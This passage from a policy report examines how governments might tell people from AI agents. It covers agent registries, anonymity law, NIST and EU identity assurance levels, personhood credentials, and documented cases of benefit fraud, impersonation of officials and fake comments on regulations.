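The registry also has weaknesses that would matter if a legislature copied it for public services. The FTC could let providers register through self-attestation and would have 180 days to evaluate each registration. A resident who runs an agent at home counts as a provider and would have to register. As the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out, the bill is written for agents that connect through a separate channel and does not address an agent that controls the user's browser and acts as the user. The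 bill also does not specify when an agent can legally bind the person it acts for.

Warner introduced the Act as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, though some accounts still describe it as a draft. The Senate referred the bill to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation.

### Federal plans to override state law

State disclosure laws may not last. An executive order of December 2025 began a federal effort against state AI laws that conflict with national policy. The White House published recommendations for legislation in March 2026, and a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, followed in June. Ungovr lists both as proposals. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the states' laws stand unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

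Much of the political argument is about what should replace the state rules. Senator Marsha Blackburn criticised suggestions by Senator Ted Cruz and others to limit state regulation without a federal law, and in March she published a draft federal framework of nearly 300 pages (Roll Call, 2026).

Pre-emption would affect some laws more than others. The December order told officials to exempt states' own procurement and use of AI from the legislation they proposed, which would spare most of the Texas and Washington rules for agencies. Congress also has less obvious grounds to interfere with California's SB 1159 and the Illinois records rule, which govern how a state runs its own procedures. A law like AB 410, which regulates how the bots of private people and companies behave, is much more vulnerable. If Congress bars such laws and enacts nothing similar, it will remove the most direct way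 to make a citizen's agent identify itself.

### Anonymous speech and the right to petition

A duty to disclose to the government also faces a constitutional objection that consumer laws mostly avoid. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Ohio, some signed only "concerned parents and tax payers". The state fined her $100 for leaving out her name. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court ruled for her, seven to two, holding that the First Amendment protects a speaker's choice to stay anonymous and that Ohio could pursue fraud through narrower laws against false statements.

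The First Amendment also protects the right to petition the government, which covers letters to officials as well as formal petitions. An agent that sends a comment is exercising its principal's rights, so it does not matter much whether software has its own rights. A statute that made every agent name its principal would forbid some people from speaking anonymously through software, as McIntyre could through leaflets.

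The Supreme Court has accepted disclosure requirements in some dealings with government. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), it upheld a registration requirement for paid lobbyists who communicate directly with Congress. In *Doe v. Reed* (2010), it held that a state could generally release the names of people who had signed a referendum petition, but it allowed for exceptions if signers could show a real risk of harassment. An identification rule for firms that send agents to lobby for clients would therefore be easier to defend in court than a rule for every resident who uses an agent to give the government an opinion.

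Supporters of agent disclosure can reply that requiring software to identify itself as an AI agent need not reveal who is using it. An email can open with "an AI agent wrote and sent this message" without revealing whose agent it is. McIntyre's leaflets would have remained anonymous under a rule that required only a note that a machine had printed them.

The reply works for an honest agent, but enforcement is harder. When a message has no label, an official who suspects software has to find out who sent it, and a human wrongly suspected may have to give up anonymity to prove they are human. Lamo and Calo (2019) raised this concern in *Regulating Bot Speech*, a law-review article about the early bot bills. Opponents of SB 1159 have raised it too. California's Brown Act lets people comment at local meetings under an alias. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection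 quotes the campaign group Oakland Privacy as arguing that officials could not accurately tell human comments from automated ones without violating commenters' privacy. The First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency could declare someone an AI and then ignore their records request.

Illinois offers a partial answer by accepting an oral or written confirmation. This is easy enough that it places little burden on anonymous people, but it would not stop a determined liar. A stricter test would catch more software but require more from people wrongly suspected of being software. A duty on providers avoids some of this conflict, because a regulator can test whether a product labels its messages without investigating any resident.

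A label can burden petitioners even when it names nobody, because officials might give less weight to comments that carry one. Those affected would include disabled people who use an agent because they cannot easily use a website or telephone. This burden would be lighter than that of being identified. However, the Supreme Court held in *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984) that the Constitution does not oblige policymakers to listen or respond. Any duty to consider a comment usually comes from a statute, which a legislature can amend.

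A tax objection has to name the taxpayer anyway, so anonymity is hardly at stake. For anonymous comments and records requests, a rule that requires only an AI label is the easiest to defend, but the label does not help an office tell whether 500 messages come from 500 people or from one.

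## What do existing identity checks prove about who is acting?

An office learns more from a login restricted to verified residents than from an AI label, because it can count the accounts and usually trace each one to a real person. But the login cannot show whether that person, someone else or an AI agent fills in the form afterwards.

Governments check identity online in two or three stages. Identity proofing, usually done once at enrolment, establishes that a person is who they claim to be. Authentication, done at each later login, establishes that whoever is logging in controls something linked to the account, such as a password or a security key. If several offices share one login service, a third stage, federation, passes the result to the office the resident wants to deal with.

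The US standards institute NIST grades each stage in its Digital Identity Guidelines (SP 800-63-4). NIST finished them in July 2025 after nearly 6,000 public comments, replacing a 2017 version. They apply to federal agencies' online services, and states, cities and companies may choose to follow them.

### Proofing at enrolment

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) divides identity proofing into three steps. The login service first collects enough documents and details to single out one person among everyone it serves. It then checks that the documents are genuine and that the details match reliable records. Finally, it checks that the documents belong to the applicant, for instance by comparing the applicant's face with a photograph or sending a code to an address on record.

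The guidelines grade identity evidence as fair, strong or superior. Fair evidence includes a bank or mobile phone account whose provider checked the customer's identity. Strong evidence must carry a photograph or other biometric and come from an issuer under public oversight. Superior evidence also contains digitally signed data, as the chip in a passport does, and its issuer must have enrolled the holder under supervision. The three identity assurance levels (IALs) combine these grades.

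| Level | Documents | Setting | Link between applicant and documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | One document of any grade; a fair one needs a photograph or a digital check | Online or in person, with or without staff | One method, such as a code sent to a validated address |
| IAL2 | One fair and one strong, or two strong, or one superior | Same as IAL1 | A check on every document, or only the strongest if staff see the applicant in person |
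| IAL3 | Same as IAL2 | In person with trained staff, who may attend by video at a supervised kiosk | A check on the strongest document; the service also keeps a biometric sample |

Systems are most likely to test for a live human during proofing. When a service compares faces remotely, its software must accept fewer than 7% of attempts to fool the camera with something like a mask or a photograph. Temoshok and colleagues also require checks for AI-generated video, but concede that these cannot stop every attack. Some frauds have passed such checks. Even perfect proofing shows only that a particular person was present when the account was opened, which may have been years ago.

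### Europe's levels and its digital wallet

The EU's eIDAS Regulation, which lets people use their national login for public services in other member states, has three assurance levels: low, substantial and high. Each level covers enrolment and login together, whereas NIST grades them separately.

At the low level, a scheme may assume that the applicant's identity evidence is genuine, and one factor, such as a password, is enough to log in. At the substantial level, the scheme must check the evidence, and a login takes two different kinds of factor. The high level adds a comparison of the applicant's face or another physical feature with an authoritative source. Its designers must also let the holder reliably protect the login against use by others. A resident can use this protection to keep other people from logging in, but can still choose to let an agent use the login.

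The EU's digital identity wallet is a phone app that must meet the high level. It holds an official identity and other documents, and the resident can choose to show a service only the details it needs. Every member state must offer at least one wallet within 24 months of the relevant implementing rules. The first of these rules took effect on 24 December 2024, so *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, from Estonia's state information authority (RIA), puts the expected deadline at the end of 2026.

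The deadline is now less than a month away, and some countries will probably miss it. The EU's cybersecurity agency said that no wallet had been deployed or certified in early 2026, according to Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* (2026). The rules for enrolling people in the wallet came out only on 8 April, according to the identity company Namirial's *Status-Check* (2026). An executive at another identity company, quoted in Biometric Update's *Will the EUDI Wallet be ready in 2026?*, expected some countries to have a basic wallet by the deadline and others to still be running pilots. Using the wallet is also voluntary, so a tax office cannot assume that every resident will have one in 2027.

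### A resident logs in and hands over to an agent

Suppose a resident wants to contest a property valuation through the tax office's website. They enter a password and approve the login on their phone. The website then gives the browser a session secret, usually in a cookie, which the browser sends with every later request so that the resident does not have to log in again for each page. The resident tells an AI agent in the browser to complete the objection and leaves to make dinner.

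Each of the agent's requests carries the same session secret. NIST's *Session Management* defines a session as a link between the service and the software the account holder runs, so the session remains valid whoever directs that software. Loosemore's advice to treat a session only as evidence of account control follows from this.

NIST asks services to make people log in again periodically to confirm that they are still there. One time limit ends a session after a period without activity, and another ends it after a set period even if it is still active. Any activity resets the first limit, so an agent's clicks can keep the session open until the second limit forces the resident to log in again.

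How much the original login still proves depends on its authentication assurance level (AAL). The requirements below come from NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels*.

| Level | What a login demands | Overall time limit | What the office still knows after the hand-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL1 | One factor, such as a password | 30 days (recommended) | Someone or something had the password, perhaps weeks ago |
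| AAL2 | Two different factors | 24 hours (recommended) | Someone or something controlled both factors within the past day |
| AAL3 | Two factors, including a cryptographic key that cannot leave its device, and a deliberate action by the user | 12 hours (required) | Whoever held the device deliberately logged in within the past 12 hours |

At AAL1, the agent may even have logged in by itself, if the resident gave it the password. This is less likely at AAL2 but still possible, because NIST only recommends a deliberate action, such as pressing a button, at that level. At AAL3, NIST requires the action to defend against malicious software that logs in without the account holder's knowledge. An AAL3 login is therefore fairly good evidence that a person took part in it, but it does not show who completed the objection ten minutes later.

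After a resident hands over to an agent, identity proofing still gives the office some assurance at IAL1 that the account belongs to the named resident, and considerably more at IAL2 or IAL3. This helps with a tax objection, because the office knows whom to contact about a mistake. But the record would look much the same if the resident's adult son had started the agent on the family computer.

A shared login service makes the timing harder to interpret. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) define federation as one identity provider supplying login results to separately run services, and set three federation assurance levels (FALs). At FAL1, the provider sends a signed statement addressed to the specific office. FAL2 adds stronger protection against an attacker who submits a stolen statement, and FAL3 also requires the resident to prove directly to the office that they control a key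 or similar device. All three levels protect the login result on its way to the office, but they don't establish who uses the browser afterwards.

The sessions at the tax office and the login service also end separately. If the office's session expires first, the login service may issue a new statement without asking the resident to do anything, so an agent could continue past the office's time limit. The login service can report when the resident last logged in, and the office can prevent this by requiring a new login if that was too long ago.

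A higher assurance level would not fix this. NIST designed the authentication levels to resist theft and says they are "not intended to protect against willful disclosure" by the account holder, and that few technical controls can detect or prevent such sharing. Handing a session to an agent is roughly like letting a relative use your account, which people have long done, except that an agent can act for thousands of residents at once.

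### Whether the standards cover agents

In the NIST guidelines, "person" means only a natural person. NIST says the guidelines do not explicitly address authentication between machines or access to a programming interface on someone's behalf. The guidelines cover the resident's login before the agent starts work, but provide no way to enrol the agent or record its mandate.

The guidelines come closest to addressing agents in a rule about access tokens, which let an application use a service on an account holder's behalf, with their permission. A token can remain valid long after the person has left, so NIST forbids services from treating it as a sign that the person is present without other evidence. The same caution would make sense for browser sessions, but NIST relies on time limits and repeated logins for those.

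Elsewhere the guidelines mostly treat automation as an attack. Temoshok and colleagues cite bots that use stolen data to submit benefit claims. NIST suggests extra checks when a login comes from an unexpected internet address, such as one belonging to a cloud service. These checks are reasonable against fraud, but they could also flag a resident whose authorised agent runs in its operator's cloud browser, and miss an agent running on the resident's own laptop. They partly depend on where the software runs, which is a poor indication of whether the resident approved.

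European rules have a similar gap. The eIDAS Regulation covers people, organisations and the people who represent either, but not software acting as a representative. Otsuka and colleagues describe the wallet as infrastructure designed for citizens. They also reject SAML, a common standard for passing login results between websites, as a basis for agent identity because it assumes a human at a browser. An agent working in the resident's browser still meets SAML's technical requirements, so the login gives the website no sign that this assumption is wrong.

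NIST is working on the problem. In February 2026 it published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Two NIST blog posts followed, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) in August and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October.

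This is still some way from a standard that a tax office could adopt. Otsuka and colleagues found that the concept paper identified five areas of work but gave no guidance on implementation. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now has a summary of the comments and a request for more. It presents agents mainly as tools that enterprises use to extend their own decision-making. Identifying agents is easier for a company that controls them than for a public office that receives agents controlled by others.

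Galluzzo, who co-wrote the NIST guidelines, has said that non-human identities may be the next great challenge in digital identity and will need new controls. GovCIO Media's *NIST Releases Overhauled Digital Identity Guidelines to Combat Modern Threats* reports Galluzzo's view that multi-factor authentication means something very different for a machine. A person can combine something they know with something they have, but software may store both in the same place. Several groups are therefore designing separate credentials for agents.

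### Personhood credentials

Ordinary identity proofing does not suit a consultation that lets people comment anonymously. The office may want to know that each comment has a different person behind it without learning anyone's name. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Steven Adler and colleagues proposed a credential for this purpose. It certifies that its issuer believes the holder is a real person who has not already received one from that issuer.

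A resident would first enrol by giving the issuer evidence, perhaps an identity document or a biometric. When the resident later comments on a local plan, their device would prove to the office that it holds a valid credential, without revealing which one. It would also supply a pseudonym that stays the same at that office but differs everywhere else. The office could therefore spot a second comment from the same credential, but could not combine its records with another office's to track the resident.

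This would limit how many participants one person can pretend to be, which neither an AI label nor an ordinary email account does. The limit applies per issuer, so if the office accepted credentials from three issuers, 500 people could present themselves as 1,500. Accepting only one issuer would solve that problem but give that issuer a great deal of power over who may comment.

The proposal has led to more design work, including *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a paper on how to make such systems secure and usable. It describes the user, the issuer and the service provider as the three basic parties. Its examples of related schemes include Idena, a blockchain that asks participants to pass a Turing test, which is meant to separate humans from machines. Such a test is a weak safeguard for a public consultation because AI models keep getting better at its tasks. A government-issued credential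 could use existing identity records, but it would have the same gaps as those records.

The paper describes personhood credentials as a way for people to show services that they are "real people—not AIs". This holds at enrolment, but not once a resident lets an agent present the credential. The office receives the same proof whether the resident or the agent wrote a comment, so it can infer that the credential was issued to a person but not that a person is now acting.

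Lending a credential does less damage to the count. If the office allows one submission per credential, a resident gains no extra influence by using their own agent. The count becomes misleading if people lend or sell their credentials to a campaign. There would still be 500 real people behind 500 comments, but they might not have chosen, or even seen, the text. An issuer could discourage this by requiring a face scan at each use, though that would be more intrusive for everyone. The scan would confirm that the holder was present at that moment, but not who wrote the text.

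### People who cannot pass the checks

Stronger identity proofing keeps out some honest residents along with impostors. GOV.UK Verify, a British national login scheme that has since closed, was forecast to sign up 90% of the people who tried. The National Audit Office found in 2019 that 48% had succeeded. The figure does not show how many of the rest lacked suitable records and how many met a technical fault or gave up.

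Failure rates also differ between demographic groups, by amounts that depend heavily on the product. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification technologies across demographics* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested five products that compared a selfie with the photograph on an identity document, using 3,991 participants. One product rejected about 10.5% of genuine users, with no measurable difference between groups. Another rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than others.

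NIST's limits allow many such errors. Automated document scanners can reject up to 10% of genuine documents and still comply, so a service that enrols a million people could wrongly refuse up to 100,000 documents on the first attempt. For face matching and other biometrics, NIST limits how far the error rate for any demographic group may exceed the overall rate. For example, if the software wrongly matches one pair in 10,000 overall, the rate for each group may be at most 25% higher.

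Other people fail before they reach the camera step. Temoshok and colleagues list people who may need help, including those who cannot obtain the required documents, disabled and older people, people with little access to computers, and people who are homeless or displaced by a disaster. A person without a bank account or credit history may have too few records for a service to check. Someone who recently moved or changed their name may have genuine documents that no longer match.

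The guidelines offer several ways around these obstacles. A service can check identity in person, or post a code to a validated address when a face comparison fails. It can also use a trusted referee, a trained person who reviews unusual cases and may accept additional documents. An applicant reference, such as a caseworker, can vouch for someone who lacks sufficient evidence, provided the reference has passed identity proofing at the same level or higher.

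These routes suggest that strong proofing need not exclude people, though it may still do so in practice. NIST recommends, but does not require, trusted referees and applicant references for adults. A code sent by post is little help to someone with no stable address, and relatives may intercept it. An in-person appointment may mean a long journey and a day without pay, and the office has to staff it. How many people the alternatives help depends on how well an agency funds them.

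The benefit of stricter identity proofing also has to justify the burden on residents. Moving from IAL1 to IAL3 makes it much harder to open an account in another person's name, which can be worthwhile for a service that pays out money. But it doesn't show whether the rightful account holder later uses an agent, so an office that raised its proofing level to detect agents would turn residents away and still not know when an agent was acting.

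NIST lets an organisation divide a service so that its less sensitive parts require a lower assurance level. A tax office could let anyone look up a valuation, require a basic login to contest one, and reserve its strictest checks for changing the bank account that receives refunds.

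## How have impersonators got money and access from public bodies?

Impersonation means posing as a real person without their consent, or as a person who does not exist. Some of the largest known losses to impersonators came from American unemployment insurance during the COVID-19 pandemic. The emergency programmes closed in September 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the losses show how much people could take without much help from AI when they had stolen data and checks were weak.

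### Unemployment benefits in the pandemic

American states run unemployment insurance under the supervision of the federal Department of Labor. In March 2020, Congress added Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) for self-employed people and others whom ordinary insurance excludes. Turner (2023), the department's inspector general, told Congress that new claims rose to ten times their usual level within about three weeks. A former employer's records can contradict a false claim for ordinary insurance, but many PUA claimants had no former employer. For the first nine months, they could certify their own eligibility without any evidence of earnings.

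Many of the impersonators posed as real workers, using personal details that Turner says were easy to obtain. Others invented people or used the Social Security numbers of the dead.

The best-known estimate of the losses comes from *Unemployment Insurance* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. It put fraud at $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of all unemployment benefits paid between April 2020 and May 2023. GAO staff reviewed a sample of payments, matched them against other federal databases and projected the results to the whole country. The Department of Labor objected that this method probably overstated the fraud. GAO disagreed, saying its range allowed for sampling error and for the difficulty of recognising fraud in the sample.

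The total covers more than impersonation. The Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* separates identity fraud from eligibility fraud, in which real claimants lie about, for example, their earnings. GAO's earlier *Unemployment Insurance* (2022) also found prison inmates who had misrepresented their eligibility and government employees who had abused their positions. Nobody has published a reliable national figure for impersonation alone.

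Other estimates of the fraud vary widely because they measure different things. The highest comes from ID.me, which sells identity checks to states, and appears in Taylor's (2024) testimony.

| Estimate | How it was made | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| $5.3 billion (GAO) | States added up the overpayments they had identified as fraudulent by March 2023 | Omits fraud that states had not found or confirmed |
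| At least $45 billion (GAO, citing the inspector general) | Investigators counted payments with warning signs, such as claims in several states or a dead person's number | Some flagged payments may be genuine, and some fraud has no flag |
| Over $60 billion (GAO) | GAO applied the lowest likely fraud rate for ordinary insurance to all the programmes | Assumes that PUA was no riskier than ordinary insurance |
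| $100–135 billion (GAO) | GAO projected from a sample of payments | The Department of Labor thinks it too high |
| $400 billion (Taylor) | ID.me combined data from 27 client states with the views of analysts and law enforcement | The company sells the remedy |

GAO's sample-based range is the most credible of these, since it neither stops at confirmed cases nor depends on a seller's judgement.

### Which checks failed, and what identity proofing changed

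For *COVID-19* (2022), auditors at the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General examined 214 paid claims from California, Georgia, Kentucky and Michigan, covering the six months from late March 2020. They estimated that 13.8% of the money, or $9.9 billion, had gone to likely fraudsters. The department's estimate for ordinary benefits in the same states was 2.8% in the three years before the pandemic.

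The four states had suspended some eligibility and payment checks to pay people faster, and they did not do enough to verify claimants' identities. A shared system could have shown them when one person claimed in several states, but 50 of the country's 53 state agencies were not using it in March 2020. The Department of Labor also let states stop their random reviews of payments for three months, which removed one of its main ways of detecting problems.

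Self-certification seems to have been particularly damaging. The auditors judged 22 of the 98 Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) claims in the sample (22%) likely to be fraudulent, against 3 of the 116 ordinary claims (3%). The two programmes served different people, so self-certification may not explain the whole gap.

Much of the fraud became visible only when investigators compared claims. One claimant in the sample gave the address of a three-bedroom house that appeared on 90 other claims, and an email address that appeared on 145. California paid 87 of the connected claims, worth about $1.57 million. It failed to verify the sampled claimant's identity and stopped paying that person 164 days after the first payment.

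In December 2020, Congress required identity checks for pandemic benefits and made Pandemic Unemployment Assistance claimants document their work. States introduced identity checks at different times in 2020 and 2021, so *Unemployment Insurance Fraud in the Debit Card Market* could compare states that had them with states that did not yet. It used data on 35 million transactions on benefit debit cards, and used machine learning to group the cards by how suspicious their activity looked. After a state began checking identities, payouts to suspicious cards fell by 27%, while payouts to other cards hardly changed.

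This is good evidence that identity proofing works but doesn't stop a lot of suspicious spending. Some impersonators presumably passed the checks, and real people who lied about their earnings would have too. Some of the suspicious cards must also have belonged to honest claimants with unusual habits.

The other systems that states adopted are harder to judge. Of the four audited states, only Michigan used both the multi-state comparison and a new identity verification service. Its estimated fraud rate was 3.9%, far below California's 19.2%, but Kentucky's was 2.2% without them. With only 214 claims across the four states, the difference between Michigan and Kentucky means little.

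The checks could also have turned away honest people even though average payouts stayed steady. *ID Verification*, by the workers' advocacy group NELP, points out that most states extended the checks to ordinary benefits, where identity fraud had been rare before the pandemic. But delay also harms claimants, and the inspector general found that at least 6.2 million people waited a month or more for pandemic benefits even under the looser rules.

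By May 2023, states had reported recovering $1.2 billion in fraudulent payments, around 1% of GAO's estimate of the total lost. Checking before payment is therefore worth far more than investigating afterwards.

### Fake students at California's community colleges

California's 116 community colleges admit almost anyone, and most applicants use the same online portal. A fraudster applies under a stolen or invented identity, enrols in a course, often online, requests financial aid and disappears once the money arrives. Fees are low, so more of the aid goes directly to the supposed student for living expenses. A financial aid director quoted in ABC30's *'Ghost Students'* says scammers choose community colleges because their admissions checks are less rigorous than those of four-year universities.

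The Associated Press obtained the colleges' fraud reports for 2024 through a public records request. The colleges reported 1.2 million fraudulent applications, which led to 223,000 suspected fake enrolments and at least $11.1 million in stolen aid that they could not recover (Fortune, 2025). Screening at application therefore stopped most of the fakes but let through nearly one in five. Later checks seem to have stopped most of the rest from collecting money, since the unrecovered loss is about $50 per suspected enrolment.

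These are the colleges' own counts, so they leave out fake students nobody suspected. RealClearInvestigations' *Waste of the Day* (2025) reports that the statewide chancellor's office put the loss at $13 million for the year to March 2025, and that the campaign group Open the Books thinks the true loss may be much higher.

LAist reports that officials suspected about 20% of applicants of fraud in 2021, 25% in January 2024 and 34% in spring 2025. Better detection could explain some of that rise. Staff at the Los Rios district around Sacramento suspected fraud in 64% of the applications they received in early 2025, even though the state portal had already screened them.

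Teachers were often the first to notice fake students. The Associated Press' *California community colleges flag broad attempted aid scam* describes an early wave of more than 65,000 fake aid applications, during which teachers saw classes fill unusually fast. At Pierce College in Los Angeles, one professor had 40 enrolled students in spring 2025, but only 16 were real. Some victims learned by chance that their identities had been used. ABC7 News' *'Ghost students' stealing millions in financial aid from CA community colleges* reports that Murat Mayor, a business analyst, was applying for aid for his teenage son when he discovered that someone had enrolled them both at colleges around the country.

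A fake student does harm even if the college never pays out. One online class in the San Francisco Bay Area filled its 50 places within minutes and had a waiting list of 100, but only six of those people were real. A strict identity check just before payment would have saved the money, but fake students would still have taken places that real students may have needed to finish their courses.

The federal government responded in 2025 because it funds much of the aid. The Department of Education warned colleges that stolen-identity fraud had reached a level that "imperils the federal student aid program", in guidance quoted in Fortune's report of the Associated Press analysis. That June, it introduced a temporary rule requiring some first-time aid applicants to show government-issued identification to their college. Fortune (2025) reports that the department had found 150,000 suspect identities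 in aid forms and $90 million in payments to ineligible students. The department traced $30 million to the identities of dead people, which checking applicants against death records should catch before any payment.

The colleges' defences appear to have improved since. *California community colleges crack down on fake students stealing financial aid* (Echelman, 2026) reports that by May 2026 fewer scammers were getting past the vetting systems. The evidence is again the colleges' monthly reports, which would also show fewer scammers getting through if the remaining fakes had become harder to spot.

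How much AI contributes is uncertain. Federal investigators say thieves use it to produce applications (Hayes, 2026, *'Ghost student' scammers are using AI to steal financial aid*). This is plausible, and AI could also write the homework that some fake students submit to stay enrolled until the aid arrives. But none of the totals separates applications that involved AI from those that didn't, and officials already suspected a fifth of applicants in 2021, before AI chatbots were widely available. There is also no evidence that AI agents ran these schemes by themselves.

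### Impostors who pose as senior officials

The evidence of AI use is better when the impostor pretends to be the government. In mid-June 2025, someone created a Signal account with the display name marco.rubio@state.gov and used AI to impersonate Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. The impostor contacted at least three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them. CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* attributes these details to a State Department cable. The department sent the cable to all its embassies and consulates on 3 July as a warning (Fortune, 2025). An official told the Associated Press at the time that the attempts had failed.

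The impersonator did not have to pass an identity check. Signal users choose their own display names, and this one only looked like an official email address. A foreign minister who received the voicemail had a name and a voice to go on, roughly the same evidence as a tax clerk who answers the telephone.

The Rubio messages resembled a wider campaign. The FBI first publicly warned of it in May 2025, noting that many of the targets were current or former senior officials. It believed then that the messages had begun that April, but by December it had found similar activity going back to 2023, well over a year before the first public warning. Its December notice, *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), describes text messages and AI-generated voice messages sent in the names of White House officials, cabinet members, members of Congress and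 senior state officials.

Some of these impostors asked for money. Others asked for copies of passports, introductions to colleagues, views on trade and security policy, or a code that would give them the target's contact list. A contact list helps an impostor choose the next target and sound familiar to them. The FBI's notice doesn't give the number of victims or their total losses, so it shows that the attempts are persistent but not how often they work.

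The FBI's main advice is to find the official's number independently and call it. It also suggests listening for odd tone and wording, but concedes that a cloned voice can sound nearly identical to the real one. Calling back is more reliable because it does not depend on detecting a fake by ear. There are no figures on whether the advice has reduced the fraud, and the campaign was still continuing according to the title of the FBI's December notice.

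Impostors also don't need a cloned voice if they take over a real account. In March 2026, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, warned that Russian intelligence had gained access to thousands of individual messaging accounts through phishing, or tricking people into giving up access (FBI and CISA, 2026). The targets included current and former American officials. A message from a stolen account comes from the right number and appears below the owner's earlier messages, so it is probably more convincing than one from a new account with a famous name.

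### Scams against the public

National totals for government-impersonation scams mostly count cases in which criminals pretend to be a public body to deceive citizens, so they cannot show how often impostors deceive public bodies themselves. A driver who pays a fake toll demand, for example, loses money to an impostor, but the toll agency has not paid anyone or given anyone access.

People reported losing about $920 million to government impersonators in 2025, up from $789 million in 2024, according to the FTC (2026). The number of reports rose by 40%, which the FTC attributes partly to text messages about unpaid tolls. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre, records 32,424 complaints and $798 million in losses, up from 17,367 complaints and $406 million in 2024 (MeriTalk, 2026). People aged 60 or over reported more than half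 of the 2025 losses.

Both agencies count only the losses that people report, so both miss some victims. Adding the two totals together could count some losses twice, because the FTC's database takes in reports from nearly 180 sources, including other government agencies, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. Losses rose by about 17% in the FTC's figures and nearly doubled in the FBI's. Reported losses are growing, but the figures don't show how fast the crime itself is growing.

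Only 260 of the FBI's 32,424 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $7.1 million, which is less than 1% of the total. This is probably an undercount because, as the FBI says of investment scams, many victims do not realise that AI was involved. In July 2026 the FBI did warn of AI-generated videos in which one of its own senior leaders seemed to direct people to a fake copy of its complaints website. But the complaints do not support the idea that AI is behind most of these scams.

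### Volume, stolen data and the size of the payout

The unemployment audit and the college reports allow a rough comparison of the average amount lost per fraudulent attempt. The auditors traced 951 unemployment claims to likely fraudsters or identity theft. States stopped 495 of them and paid about $7.1 million on the other 456, an average of about $7,500 across all 951 claims. In California's colleges, the unrecovered loss averaged about $9 per fraudulent application. The unemployment figure is somewhat inflated because the auditors began with people whom states had already paid, but the difference is still very large.

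A criminal who gets $7,500 from a claim can justify spending hours on it, but a scheme that yields $9 per application is profitable only if applications cost almost nothing to make or a few of them bring in large sums. AI agents are therefore likely to matter most in the second kind of fraud, because the work of filling in forms used to protect programmes with small payouts. This is an inference from the costs, and nobody has yet measured the effect. Impostors who pose as cabinet members work differently, choosing a few targets whose trust is very valuable.

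Stolen data made the large schemes possible because a real name and number can pass any check that only compares details with a record. Higher assurance levels help because they require something that a list of stolen details does not contain, such as a match with the applicant's face. A duty to disclose AI use would have done much less, because someone who is lying about their name has no reason to admit to using AI.

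Investigators in these cases looked for many claims that shared an address, an email account or a telephone number. Such patterns will need careful interpretation once honest agents become common, because an accountant, a claims firm or the operator of a popular agent might produce much the same pattern while filing for thousands of real clients with their consent. An office that blocked every such cluster would stop some fraud, but it would also refuse legitimate claimants who used the same service.

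## How have fake and automated comments affected public rulemaking?

People who fake comments on proposed regulations are usually after influence, since commenting pays nothing. US federal agencies write rules to fill in the details of statutes, and the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires them to use notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposal and invites interested people to send "written data, views, or arguments". It must consider the relevant points they raise and justify its final decision in light of them. Weiss notes in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* that no single comment obliges an agency to take any particular action.

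### Comments are not votes

An agency may adopt a rule that most commenters oppose, as long as it addresses the substance of their comments. If one engineer shows that a required valve would fail in cold weather, the agency has to answer the point. But if people write only that they dislike the valve, the agency learns little more from a million comments than from a few thousand.

The number of comments carries some weight in practice, although in theory fake comments should not sway agencies, because inventing more people does not improve an argument. An essay for the Center for Progressive Reform, which cites more than 4 million comments on a 2014 proposal about power plants, argues that agencies should take mass expressions of opinion more seriously. Many state and local regulators also answer to boards of elected politicians, who have their own reasons to consider how many people write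 in. Christopher Cabaldon, the state senator who wrote California's SB 1159, says in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* that the effort of taking part used to help officials judge what mattered to people. If AI removes that effort, officials can learn less from the number of comments they receive.

### The net neutrality comments of 2017

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking, slowing or charging extra for particular websites. The FCC received more than 22 million comments. After an investigation, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake, the Associated Press reported (Arbel, 2021). Almost all of the fake comments came from three sources.

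| Who produced the fake comments | Number | Position | Names on the comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing firms working for a campaign that the broadband industry funded | 8.5 million | For repeal | Real people who had not agreed |
| A 19-year-old college student | 7.7 million | Against repeal | Invented by software |
| Someone the investigators could not identify | 1.6 million | Against repeal | Invented by software |

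The industry-funded group Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on the comment campaign. The marketing firms were supposed to recruit real supporters, mostly by showing people an appeal alongside offers such as discounted children's films. According to passages from James's report reproduced in Law&Crime, they fabricated responses instead. One comment in favour of repeal bore the name of Kenneth Langsam, a New Yorker who had died seven years earlier. According to the report's headings, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Fake Comments*, the campaign produced 9 million comments and letters, including over half a million letters to Congress. The spending works out to a little under 50 cents per comment or letter.

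James found no evidence that the broadband companies or their lobbying firm directly knew of the fraud, and did not find that they had broken New York law. But the report concluded that the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs. Three of the marketing firms agreed to pay a total of $4.4 million (Axios, *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments*, 2021), and three more suppliers later settled for $615,000 (Insurance Journal, 2023).

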